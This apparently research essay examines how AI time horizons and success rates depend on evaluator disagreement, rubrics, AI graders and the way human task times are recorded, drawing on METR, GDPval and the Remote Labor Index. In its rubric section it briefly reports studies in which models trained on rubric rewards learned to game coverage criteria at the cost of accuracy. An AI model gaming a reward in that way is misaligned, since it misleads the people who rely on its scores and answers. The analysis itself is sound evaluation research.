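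Ackerman's 2026 study of giving up included three experiments with 596 people. Changes to the experimental conditions affected how often people gave up, but they did so at about the same level of confidence, even when the incentives changed. This suggests that a payment scheme could change the share of attempts people abandon without changing how hopeless a problem has to seem before they abandon it.

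Discarding abandoned attempts, as METR does, can substantially lower the average completion time. If two people pass after 3 and 5 hours and a third gives up after 6, the geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. If the third person would have passed after 12 hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be 5.6 hours. A January 2026 METR note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors adds that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than that.

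Similar incentives apply to professional work. A freelancer who writes the heat pump report for a fixed fee earns nothing more from a tenth hour, except perhaps a better reputation or another commission, while one who charges by the hour earns more for each extra hour the client accepts. Their recorded times could differ greatly even if they were equally skilled and had the same instructions.

When an HCAST participant gives up early, the scoring program marks the attempt as a failure, and METR can leave the time out of its data. But a freelancer who loses interest in the heat pump report after six hours still has a report to hand in. Those six hours look like the time the task takes unless somebody reads the report and decides it isn't good enough.

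## Who judges whether the work is good enough

Two evaluators may disagree about whether the freelancer's six-hour report is good enough. Such disagreements affect both the human times in the data and how often an AI system appears to succeed. Whether adding more evaluators would help depends on why the evaluators disagree.

### Error, severity and taste

Suppose several people score policy reports out of 100. The score that evaluator $j$ gives report $i$ has four parts:

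$$s_{ij} = q_i + m_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The term $q_i$ is the average score the report would get from everyone qualified to judge it. The evaluator's severity, $m_j$, is how far above or below average they score reports in general. Their taste, $v_{ij}$, is how much more or less they value this report than others do, for reasons they would still defend after a second reading. Random error, $e_{ij}$, is the part of the score that would change if they read the report again on another day.

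If the quality of a large batch of reports follows a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, 16% pass a quality target of 75 when judges score them without error. Random error in the scores with a standard deviation of 10 raises the pass rate to 24%. Far more reports lie below the target than above it, so more pass by mistake than fail by mistake. If most reports were above the target, the same error would lower the pass rate.

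An evaluator who is 5 points stricter than average passes 7% of the reports, and one who is 5 points more lenient passes 31%. Being 5 points stricter has the same effect as raising the target by 5 points. If a report gains 5 points each time the hours spent on it double, the human time needed to satisfy the stricter evaluator rises from 8 hours to 16.

Evaluators with different tastes can pass the same share of reports but disagree about which ones should pass. Suppose half the evaluators care only about evidence and the other half only about practical advice. Scores for each quality follow the bell curve above, and reports with good evidence are no more likely than others to give good advice. Every evaluator passes 16% of the reports, but two evaluators, one from each group, would both pass only 2.5%.

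| Disagreement | Pass rate, one evaluator | Pass rate, average of 16 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% |
| Random error | 24% | 17% |
| All evaluators 5 points stricter | 7% | 7% |
| All evaluators 5 points laxer | 31% | 31% |
| Half value evidence, half value advice | 16% | 8% |

Averaging reduces random error because independent errors tend to cancel. It also balances strict and lax members of a panel, but the result still reflects that panel's average standard. A panel of sixteen academics and a panel of sixteen civil servants could each produce a very stable pass rate, and the two rates could still be far apart.

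Averaging doesn't settle differences in taste either. Suppose half the panel values evidence and gives a report 95, while the other half values advice and gives it 50. The report averages 72.5 and fails, although half the panel considers it excellent. Adding evaluators makes the average more precise but can't show whether the client needs evidence or advice.

### Many readers of the same essays

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 people grade the same 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They could choose from nine grades and had no common standard, because the researchers wanted to see how people grade without controls. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

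Those figures make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, since a few unusual grades among 53 can cover most of a nine-point scale. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is more informative. If two readers with that correlation each passed the half of the papers they liked best, they would agree on about 60% of the papers (assuming their grades follow bell curves), compared with 50% if they passed half at random. Averaging would help a lot, since the mean grades of two separate panels of ten readers would have a correlation of about 0.8.

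Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half the variation in grades to random error or the preferences of individual readers. Separating the two would require people to grade the same papers twice. In the rest of the variation, they found substantial agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought" with different standards. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier study of 20 readers and 38 essays, also found considerable agreement, but only three weak groupings of readers, which could have arisen by chance.

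Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so a panel of executives may not share a standard of good writing particular to executives.

Examiners try to reduce these differences by training readers and giving them a rubric, a set of criteria for awarding marks. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) review earlier research on marking and report that people using a rubric can agree closely, partly because it limits what they consider. They add that close agreement doesn't prove that readers are judging quality, because readers may have converged on superficial features only loosely related to it.

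### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

An analysis may be easier to judge than an essay if competent people agree on the right answer, because an evaluator could then check for it. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested how far they agree. Twenty-nine teams analysed the same records of 2,053 professional footballers to determine whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Of the 61 analysts, 38 had doctorates.

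Twenty teams found a statistically significant relationship between skin tone and red cards, and nine did not. The median estimate was that players with very dark skin had 31% higher odds of a red card than players with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 11% lower to 193% higher, but the extremes are a little misleading because 26 of the 29 estimates lay between 11% lower and 48% higher, and the two highest were very imprecise. Still, a client who hired one of these teams at random would have had a 9 in 29 chance of being told there was no significant relationship.

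The teams chose 21 combinations of variables to adjust for, such as a player's position, height or league. Some teams may have understood the question differently. An analyst can compare the rates directly to find out whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards, but has to compare otherwise similar players to find out whether referees discriminate. The request did not specify which comparison to make, much as the request for a heat pump report did not specify how thorough the report should be.

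The teams rated one another's methods before seeing any results. The median estimate was 31% higher odds among the analyses they trusted more and 28% among the rest, and the estimates varied about equally in both groups. Later, analysts with relevant expertise checked each method for seven possible statistical problems, and their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the results (0.06). Teams with more statistical experience disagreed among themselves as much as the others did. An evaluator would therefore have had to either pass contradictory reports based on their methods or fail competent work because of its conclusion.

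Discussion brought the analysts closer to agreement. After they debated the results, the standard deviation of the team leaders' beliefs about the hypothesis fell from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale, and 78% of the analysts eventually agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. A panel that discusses its judgments may reach a clearer verdict than one whose members only submit scores, although some members may be deferring to others.

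### Research judged by the people who asked for it

A client knows better than any outside evaluator what the work is for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to using clients as evaluators. They worked with researchers who had submitted two unpublished papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, \$3,000 for its use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

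The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The first paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. Its reviewer, David Africa, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. The traits the paper studied appeared hand-picked, and one of its measures was possibly circular.

For the second paper, the agent had to design a way to detect when new data differ from what a model of tabular data expects. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". He also thought the paper added little to earlier work. Both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to see what mattered.

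The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their literature reviews impressed both reviewers. The work would have passed a test that checked whether the code ran, but the reviewers objected to the evidence the agents chose and the conclusions they drew from it.

The study was small, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failings, and they plan to test newer models.

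An independent panel would avoid the reviewers' personal stake, but panels of experts disagree too. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing. Both figures hold if each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and only about 12 are accepted by both. The committees would then have the same pass rate, even though each rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

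Disagreements like these are most likely for papers near the borderline. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below it, so other experts would probably have rejected the agents' papers too.

The client's verdict is enough for the client's own purposes, because the job isn't done if they can't use the report. A claim about what an AI system can do for clients in general needs verdicts from many clients, or from a panel that represents them. Collecting these verdicts is expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time for judging work on just 30 legal tasks at about \$48,500.

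### Whether a rubric restores the endpoint

A possible reply is that somebody can write the criteria before the work begins. The heat pump report might have to compare five manufacturers, give sales figures for three years and include a forecast. It would be finished when it met every criterion, just as munge_data is finished when the script converts the files. Whoever wrote the criteria would already have settled the questions of severity and taste.

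Rubrics can produce much closer agreement. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated ways of grading AI health advice with the judgments of six health experts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, a grader that applied general principles scored 0.291, while one that answered specific yes-or-no questions scored 0.876.

Somebody still has to decide how strict the rubric should be. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) and *DRBench Pro* (2026), two benchmarks for AI systems that write research reports, both let graders mark a criterion as partly satisfied, but count it as unmet when converting verdicts to yes or no. Giving half marks would be laxer, as would requiring a report to meet 70% of the criteria instead of 90%.

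A more serious difficulty is that work can satisfy the criteria and still be poor. The heat pump report could compare five manufacturers and forecast sales, but base the forecast on an absurd assumption. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes this problem in ExpertLongBench, a set of long writing tasks from nine fields with checklists written by experts. On average, AI models covered more than two thirds of the checklist items, but coverage correlated only weakly with accuracy. The best model scored 33.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines correctness with completeness.

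Checklists can rank people in the wrong order. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues of a practical examination for doctors. Experienced clinicians scored better than trainees when examiners rated their overall performance, but worse when examiners used checklists. Perhaps the experienced doctors skipped steps they didn't need. The paper also cites a 1998 study in which experts' overall ratings were more reliable and more valid than checklists.

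Trying hard to satisfy a rubric can make work worse in other ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, rewarding it for meeting the rubrics' criteria. AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

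Those judges were AI systems, so the ones without a rubric could have been wrong. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar conflict in medical consultations using physicians' criteria. Training on a rubric that rewarded coverage raised the coverage score but lowered the score on the physicians' criteria. One answer put the advice to seek emergency care after two thousand characters of other text. The study's remedy is a better rubric, so the study is stronger evidence against counting covered points than against rubrics in general.

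Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against head-to-head comparison, in which an evaluator picks the better of two pieces of work on the same task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality for each task. Practising lawyers then scored the documents with rubrics written by other legal experts, or compared them in pairs. The comparisons put the documents in almost the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time.

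The gap was smaller for single judgments. Comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The result also depends on how the researchers created the differences in quality, and on rubrics from a collection compiled in 2024. A 2026 model may have met most of the rubrics' criteria at all three quality levels. A comparison alone can't replace an endpoint, because the better of two reports may still be too poor to use.

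Rubrics create an endpoint, but only for the task of meeting the rubric. How closely this resembles the original task depends on whether experts can list most of what makes the work good. They probably can for a reproduction of published results, but they will find it harder for an argument. *RubricAtlas* (2026), for example, extracts requirements from expert reports and uses them to check whether an AI system's report contains the necessary analyses, but treats the validity of the report's argument as a separate question.

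### AI systems as graders

Checking thousands of criteria by hand is slow, so benchmarks for long reports often use AI graders. The evidence for these graders depends on how researchers ask experts to assess them. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people with research experience reviewed an AI grader's verdicts on 254 criteria from ten cases, and judged the verdict reasonable in 97.5% of their individual checks. But they saw the grader's score and explanation first, and a person can find a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one.

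Independent ratings are a harder test. *DEER* (2025) compared five AI models' ratings of 45 long reports with those of experts, two per report, who knew the subject. The correlation with the experts fell when the models used a rubric with many fine-grained items, and was highest when the models also had guidance that experts had written for the particular task. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from dividing a rubric into parts. Doing so raised the rank correlation between AI and human scores from 0.437 to at most 0.464 on one complicated essay question, but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.536 to 0.167 on another set of tasks.

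Kirgis and colleagues' agents also used AI reviewers to improve their papers. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, but listed the most damaging ones alongside many minor complaints. They were also more lenient than the experts. One tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents' own reviews mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

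AI graders may also prefer longer answers, certain writing styles and the output of systems like themselves, according to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research tools. The evidence on length is mixed. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.15 between an answer's length and its score. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers favoured AI-written research papers even though they were shorter than the human-written ones.

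The evidence that style matters is stronger. *LLM-REVal* used an AI system to rephrase papers by human authors without changing their content. With 40% of the text rephrased, the average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94, enough to change the decision on a borderline paper. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with versions of the same content that added formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 pairs, four of the five AI graders chose the formatted version more often than human readers did. The humans agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which suggests that the formatting made little difference to them.

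An AI grader's preference for headings is consistent, like a person's taste, so averaging a hundred runs of the same grader reduces random variation but leaves the preference intact. Combining graders from different developers helps only if their preferences differ, and four of these five graders leaned the same way.

An AI grader that agrees with human experts may still be unreliable. *SurveyLens* (2026) had experts compare long literature surveys written by AI systems, and their choices suggested that section titles and headings partly influenced how they judged the content. An AI grader could agree with such experts because it also favours well-organised text.

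## Four ways to define success and duration together

A time horizon needs evaluators to judge success and a human time for work that meets the same standard. METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors shows that a recorded time can be for work that does not meet that standard. In one of the repairs that Kwa and colleagues timed, the maintainer took 20 minutes and got full marks. The contractor took 113 minutes and got 0.25 out of 1, the mark for work that needs changes before METR can use it, so 113 minutes is the time for an unfinished repair.

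This can happen on every open-ended task, so researchers have to define success and duration together. There are four main ways to do it.

| Definition | Fixed in advance | Measured | How often a typical person succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | The quality target | How long people take to reach it | Always, if they keep working |
| Fixed time | The human time | The quality people reach | About half the time |
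| One human deliverable | A person's finished work and its recorded time | How often the AI's work is at least as good | Half the time, or more if ties count |
| Break-even time | The AI's work | The human time at which evaluators have no overall preference | Half the time, at the break-even time |

The policy report can show how the definitions differ. An average writer's report scores 60 after one hour and gains 5 points with each doubling of time. Suppose writers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each writer stays the same number of points above or below the average however long they work. An AI system's report scores 75.

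### Fixing the target and timing people

For each HCAST task that allows partial scores, METR set a fixed target score that applies to both people and AI systems. Where no human attempt succeeded, METR used a forecast from the task's creator, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well AI systems do without writing out their reasoning.

If the target for the policy report is 75, the task is 8 hours long and the AI passes. Raising the target to 80 makes it a 16-hour task, which the AI fails. The AI would pass every target that takes an average writer up to 8 hours and none that takes longer.

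METR counts only the times of successful attempts. It kept 286 of about 460 HCAST attempts after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

Dropping failures distorts the human time more when people differ a lot. A policy writer who is 10 points better than average reaches a score of 75 in 2 hours, and one who is 10 points worse needs 32. If everyone works until they reach 75, the geometric mean is 8 hours. But if the researchers stop everyone after 8 hours and drop those who haven't finished, half the writers remain, and their geometric mean is about 2.6 hours. The AI would then get credit for a 2.6-hour task instead of an 8-hour one, although neither its report nor the target has changed.

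A fixed target also requires people to know when they have reached it. A programmer asked to make code 30 times as fast can time the code, but a policy writer has no similar way to measure a draft's quality. If writers could submit drafts until one passed, random error in the scores would let many finish too early. Suppose the target is 75, a draft deserves 65, and each reading adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The draft has a 16% chance of scoring at least 75 on one reading and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving drafts at regular intervals and using all the scores together to estimate when the average writer reached 75.

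### Fixing the time and scoring people

For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours and used people's average score as the passing mark. If scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of those people pass.

For the policy report, eight hours of human work sets a passing mark of 75, which the AI just reaches. Sixteen hours sets a mark of 80, which it misses. On an average quality-time curve, a study that fixes the hours and looks up the quality would reach the same answer as one that fixes the quality and looks up the hours.

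The answers differ when researchers have only a few people's scores. If four writers score 70 and a fifth scores 95, the average is 75 but only one person in five passes. With four writers and a standard deviation of 10, the average will also typically be off from the true value by about 5 points, which is as much as it would change if the writers had twice or half the time.

The scoring scale can also change the passing mark. In one RE-Bench task, people speed up a program that trains a language model, and the score is based on the logarithm of its running time. Suppose three people's versions take 1, 10 and 100 seconds. Averaging the logarithms gives a passing mark of 10 seconds, while averaging the times gives 37 seconds. A 20-second version would fail the first mark and pass the second. The median would be 10 seconds either way, so it would make a better passing mark.

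Fixing the time makes a 50% success rate easy to interpret. If about half of the people given eight hours reach the passing mark, then people with eight hours have an eight-hour time horizon, as one would expect. This doesn't hold for HCAST, where METR uses only the times of people who succeeded.

METR nevertheless fits one curve to the HCAST and RE-Bench results. An AI system that passes half its attempts at an HCAST task succeeds half as often as the people whose times METR used, while a system that passes half its attempts at a RE-Bench task does about as well as a typical person with eight hours. OpenAI's o3 passed 40% of its RE-Bench attempts, which would put its horizon on those seven tasks not far below eight hours. But its overall horizon was 110 minutes, and for that horizon the formula, with the slope used in earlier examples, would predict a success rate of only 22% on eight-hour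 tasks.

The difference could be due to the particular tasks, since there are only seven. o1 passed only 7% of its attempts, so RE-Bench's passing marks are not easy in general. They may even be too high, because the people who set them could use AI tools. But a reader who knows only the 110-minute figure cannot tell that "success" meant something different on the longest tasks.

Kwa and colleagues also tried using the scores directly, without a passing mark, so an average score of 0.5 counted as 50% success. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, a horizon of nearly two hours. They think this method gets more information from the RE-Bench tasks but overstates the horizons of recent models, because scoring 0.5 on average is usually easier than matching a person half the time. For the policy report, an AI that scores 75 out of 100 would get 75% credit regardless of how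 much time the human writers had.

Fixing the time also doesn't establish whether the work is usable. If a task is so difficult that eight hours is barely enough to start, an AI system can match the average person's attempt and still produce work no client would want.

### Comparing the AI's work with one human deliverable

Evaluators can compare the AI's work with a person's, which requires neither a target nor a numerical score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test AI systems on professional work. It covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and accounting, from nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's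 finished work. One accounting task is to prepare a profit and loss report for a music tour.

The professionals estimated how long each task had taken them, and others in the same occupation checked and corrected the estimates. The average for the 220 public tasks was 404 minutes, or nearly 7 hours. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours and a median of 5 for the same tasks, which ranged from half an hour to 100 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misjudged their times. Nobody recorded how good the work was halfway through, or how good it would have been with twice the time.

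To grade the AI systems, other experts in the occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and decided which was better. Their first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each AI system, which would take about 3,600 hours at that pace, although experts presumably work faster once they know the task. The grading was not perfectly blind, because AI systems have recognisable habits. Claude often wrote in the first person, for example, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

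Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them saw a tie. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The five-point gap understates the automated grader's shortfall, because two people choosing winners at random would agree half the time. Agreement was also highest for the weakest AI systems, whose work is easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Comparisons become less reliable as AI systems approach human quality, near the 50% win rate at which the time horizon is defined.

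Of the seven AI systems tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. AI companies have since released several newer generations of models, so this score is out of date. It is also slightly further from human quality than it looks, because ties count for both sides. If 10% of comparisons are ties, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 55% of the time.

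Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts examine the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the professional's. About 29% of their verdicts were that the work was bad or catastrophic, and 23% were that it was actually better than the professional's. Defining success as producing usable work would therefore give GPT-5 a much higher success rate on the same documents.

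The AI systems won most often on tasks under two hours and less often as the tasks got longer. So the experts' estimates contain some information about difficulty, even though they depend on memory and on when each expert decided to stop.

A comparison can also become harder for an AI system as the human time gets shorter. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared AI systems' work with two human versions of each of the 220 public tasks, one by an expert working alone and one by an expert using AI. The experts who used AI took about 23% less time. GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, matched or beat their work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted work. If the two versions were plotted as separate tasks on a time-horizon graph, the shorter task would be much harder.

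This result depends on an AI grader, which agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. The grader may also have scored the AI-assisted work higher for its style. But a drop of half is large, and it could have happened because AI tools can let a person do better work in less time. That makes hours a poor guide to quality when some people use these tools and others don't.

Reviewing the AI's work also takes time. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that experts who reviewed all of GPT-5's output on the GDPval tasks could work at most 3.6 times as fast as they would alone, even if all of it were good enough to use.

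### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines a comparison with a test of whether the work is good enough to use. The researchers bought 240 finished projects, mostly from experienced freelancers, in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes the original instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The freelancers reported an average of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5.

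Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the instructions as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

These two conditions can conflict. Suppose the client for the policy report would accept anything that scores at least 70, and the freelancer's version scores 80. An AI report that scores 75 is good enough for the client but not as good as the freelancer's. It doesn't clearly fit any grade on Mazeika and colleagues' three-point scale. The lowest grade is for work a client would reject, and the next requires the work to satisfy the instructions as well as the freelancer's does.

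The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In the original test, even the best AI system succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

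The evaluators also spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each judgment, compared with 109 minutes for a first GDPval comparison, and they knew which version was the AI's. Eleven minutes is enough to reject an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and many of the early failures were similar. Nearly 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Such work would fail almost any quality target. But eleven minutes may not be enough to find a wrong assumption in a data analysis that took a freelancer a week.

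AI systems now do considerably better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents results for three newer models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates these results to July 2026. The models had better software for using tools than earlier systems, so some of the improvement came from that software.

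GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but succeeded on only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Task length explains little of the gap. The median project took 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval, and if success fell with length as steeply as it does on METR's software tasks, a 39% success rate would drop only to about 24%. The projects also involve more design, audio and video, and their evaluators used a different standard. The results don't show how much each of these differences matters, but they do show that "succeeds half the time on tasks of about ten hours" could describe very different abilities.

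Both sets consist of fairly self-contained tasks with clear instructions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores to accompany greater usefulness, but caution that even very high scores would not mean that AI systems could do whole jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

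Comparing the AI's policy report with one person's work makes the result depend on who that person was. If an average writer spent 8 hours on the human version, it scores 75, the same as the AI's. If the writer was 10 points better than average, it scores 85 and the AI loses, and if they were 10 points worse, it scores 65 and the AI wins. The recorded time is 8 hours in all three cases. Over many tasks with different writers, these differences average out, but only if the writers are typical of the people whose time the horizon represents.

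### Varying the human's time

Researchers could instead give people different amounts of time to find the break-even time, which is when evaluators prefer the human's work and the AI's equally often.

For the policy report, the break-even time is 8 hours. If evaluators judge without error, the AI's report beats 84% of the reports people write in 2 hours, 69% of those they write in 4 hours, 50% at 8 hours, 31% at 16 hours and 16% at 32 hours. This method gives a result in hours without requiring anyone to decide which score is good enough.

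In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed a similar way to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. His label for such a system is "t-AGI", where *t* is how long the human experts get to work. To earn it, the AI has to outperform the majority of those experts on more than half of all cognitive tasks. The AI itself has no time limit. A one-hour AGI would write better short articles than most experts could in an hour, and a one-day AGI would write more insightful essays than most experts could in a day.

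A break-even time describes one task or one kind of work, and Ngo's *t* is roughly the median of a system's break-even times across tasks. A system with a break-even time of one hour on 40% of tasks and ten hours on the other 60% would be a ten-hour AGI.

A commenter on Ngo's post argued that summarising an extremely long book would take a person a month, but that AI systems might soon do it. Ngo replied that greater skill improves a summary only gradually, so AI systems could soon write a passable summary, but it would be much longer before they could beat one that a typical expert had spent a month on. The commenter was in effect using a low, fixed target. A person can write a passable summary in much less than a month, so an AI system that writes one has not shown that it can match a month of human work.

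Engineering studies come close to measuring break-even times. In RE-Bench and PaperBench, AI systems outscored people early on but fell behind later, so their average scores crossed in between. These studies used numerical scores rather than preferences, but the idea is the same. For writing and design, Powers and Fowles varied how long people could spend on an essay but had no AI essays for comparison, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have AI work but only one main human version of each task. It is unclear whether anyone in these fields has both varied people's time and compared the results with AI work.

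Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. Suppose that for each of 20 reports, three people write a version in 2 hours, three others in 8 hours and three more in 32 hours. The writing would take 2,520 hours in total, almost exactly as long as the human attempts in METR's original study. If three experts each compared all 180 reports with the AI's, at 109 minutes per comparison, they would need about 980 more hours.

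Separate groups are necessary because people plan their work around the deadline. A writer with 32 hours may spend the first two reading and have written nothing by then, while a writer with two hours starts on the report almost immediately. Using the long project's early drafts in place of two-hour reports would make people look slower than they are and overstate the AI's break-even time.

The break-even time can also be extremely sensitive to small differences in score. If the average writer's score levels off at 80, as on the curve with a ceiling, an AI report that scores 75 has a break-even time of 9 hours and one that scores 79 has a break-even time of 18 hours. A report that scores 81 has no break-even time, because the average writer never catches up. A forecaster who saw the first two times might conclude that the AI's capability had doubled, and wouldn't know how to interpret the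 missing time for the third report.

Evaluators' tastes can have the same effect. Suppose half of them always prefer the AI's report because of its layout, and the other half judge only the content. However long people work on the content of their own reports, the AI still gets at least half the votes. Asking evaluators for their reasons, or giving both reports the same layout, would help show whether a very long break-even time reflects the quality of the AI's analysis.

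### The same report under each definition

In the simplest version of the example, all four definitions match the AI's report to 8 hours of human work. If the writers or the evaluators change, the definitions give different results for the same report.

| What changes | Target of 75 | Average score after 8 hours | Comparison with one 8-hour report | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes an 8-hour task | Just passes | 50% chance of winning | 8 hours |
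| Writers are 10 points better | Passes a 2-hour task | Fails | 16% chance of winning | 2 hours |
| Evaluators score all reports 5 points lower | Fails a 16-hour task | Just passes | 50% chance of winning | 8 hours |
| Evaluators score only the AI's report 5 points higher | Passes an 8-hour task | Passes | 69% chance of winning | 16 hours |

When the writers are better, the AI still succeeds under the fixed-target definition but fails under the fixed-time definition. The two results are consistent, since one is about a 2-hour task and the other about an 8-hour task. But anyone who compared only the success rates would think the AI had done well in one study and badly in the other.

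Stricter evaluators change the result only under the fixed-target definition, because under the other three they also give the human's work lower scores. The other three are therefore more convenient for comparing AI systems with people, particularly when different studies use different panels. But they don't help a client who needs the higher standard. If a government department can't publish a report that scores below 75, it gains nothing from knowing that most people would also have scored 70 in the same circumstances.

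If evaluators favour the AI's report by 5 points, its break-even time doubles. With the fixed target, this bias makes no difference here because the report would have passed anyway, but it would matter a great deal for a report that deserved 72.

The same evaluators could compare the AI's work with a person's and also judge whether a client could use it. An expert who has already spent 109 minutes on a GDPval comparison would need very little extra time to make that judgment. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the usefulness of GPT-5's work only where it had lost the comparison. Rating every deliverable, including the human ones, would show how often professionals produce work a client could use.

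## What a logistic curve means when success is a matter of degree

An experiment to find the break-even time for the policy report would show how the AI's win rate falls as people get longer to work. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the win rate would follow the same S-shape that METR fits to software tasks, with a slope and a 50% point measured in hours. But the slopes have different causes, because METR's curve describes many tasks that each have one human time, while this one describes a single task on which people spend different amounts of time.

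### Many tasks or one

In METR's fit, the slope shows how much harder tasks get for an AI system as human completion time rises. An eight-hour task is different work from a one-hour task, and usually harder. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI performance on ordinary office work, suggests that the slope may reflect how many steps of a task depend on one another.

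The AI's policy report stays the same whether the person had one hour or 32 to write theirs, so the difficulty of the AI's task can't explain the slope. No published study seems to have worked out what does, but the derivation is short.

Let the quality of the human report after $t$ hours be $a + b \ln t$, and the quality of the AI's report be $q$. An evaluator compares the two and sees the difference in quality plus a random error. The error follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Its scale, $s$, sets how large the errors usually are, and their standard deviation is about $1.8s$. The probability that the evaluator prefers the AI's report is then

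$$P(\text{AI preferred}) = \sigma\left(\frac{q - a - b \ln t}{s}\right)$$

At the break-even time, $h$, the two reports are equally good, so $q = a + b \ln h$. Rearranging gives

$$\ln h = \frac{q-a}{b}$$

Substituting $b \ln h$ for $q - a$ in the first formula gives

$$P(\text{AI preferred}) = \sigma\left(\frac{b}{s}\,(\ln h - \ln t)\right)$$

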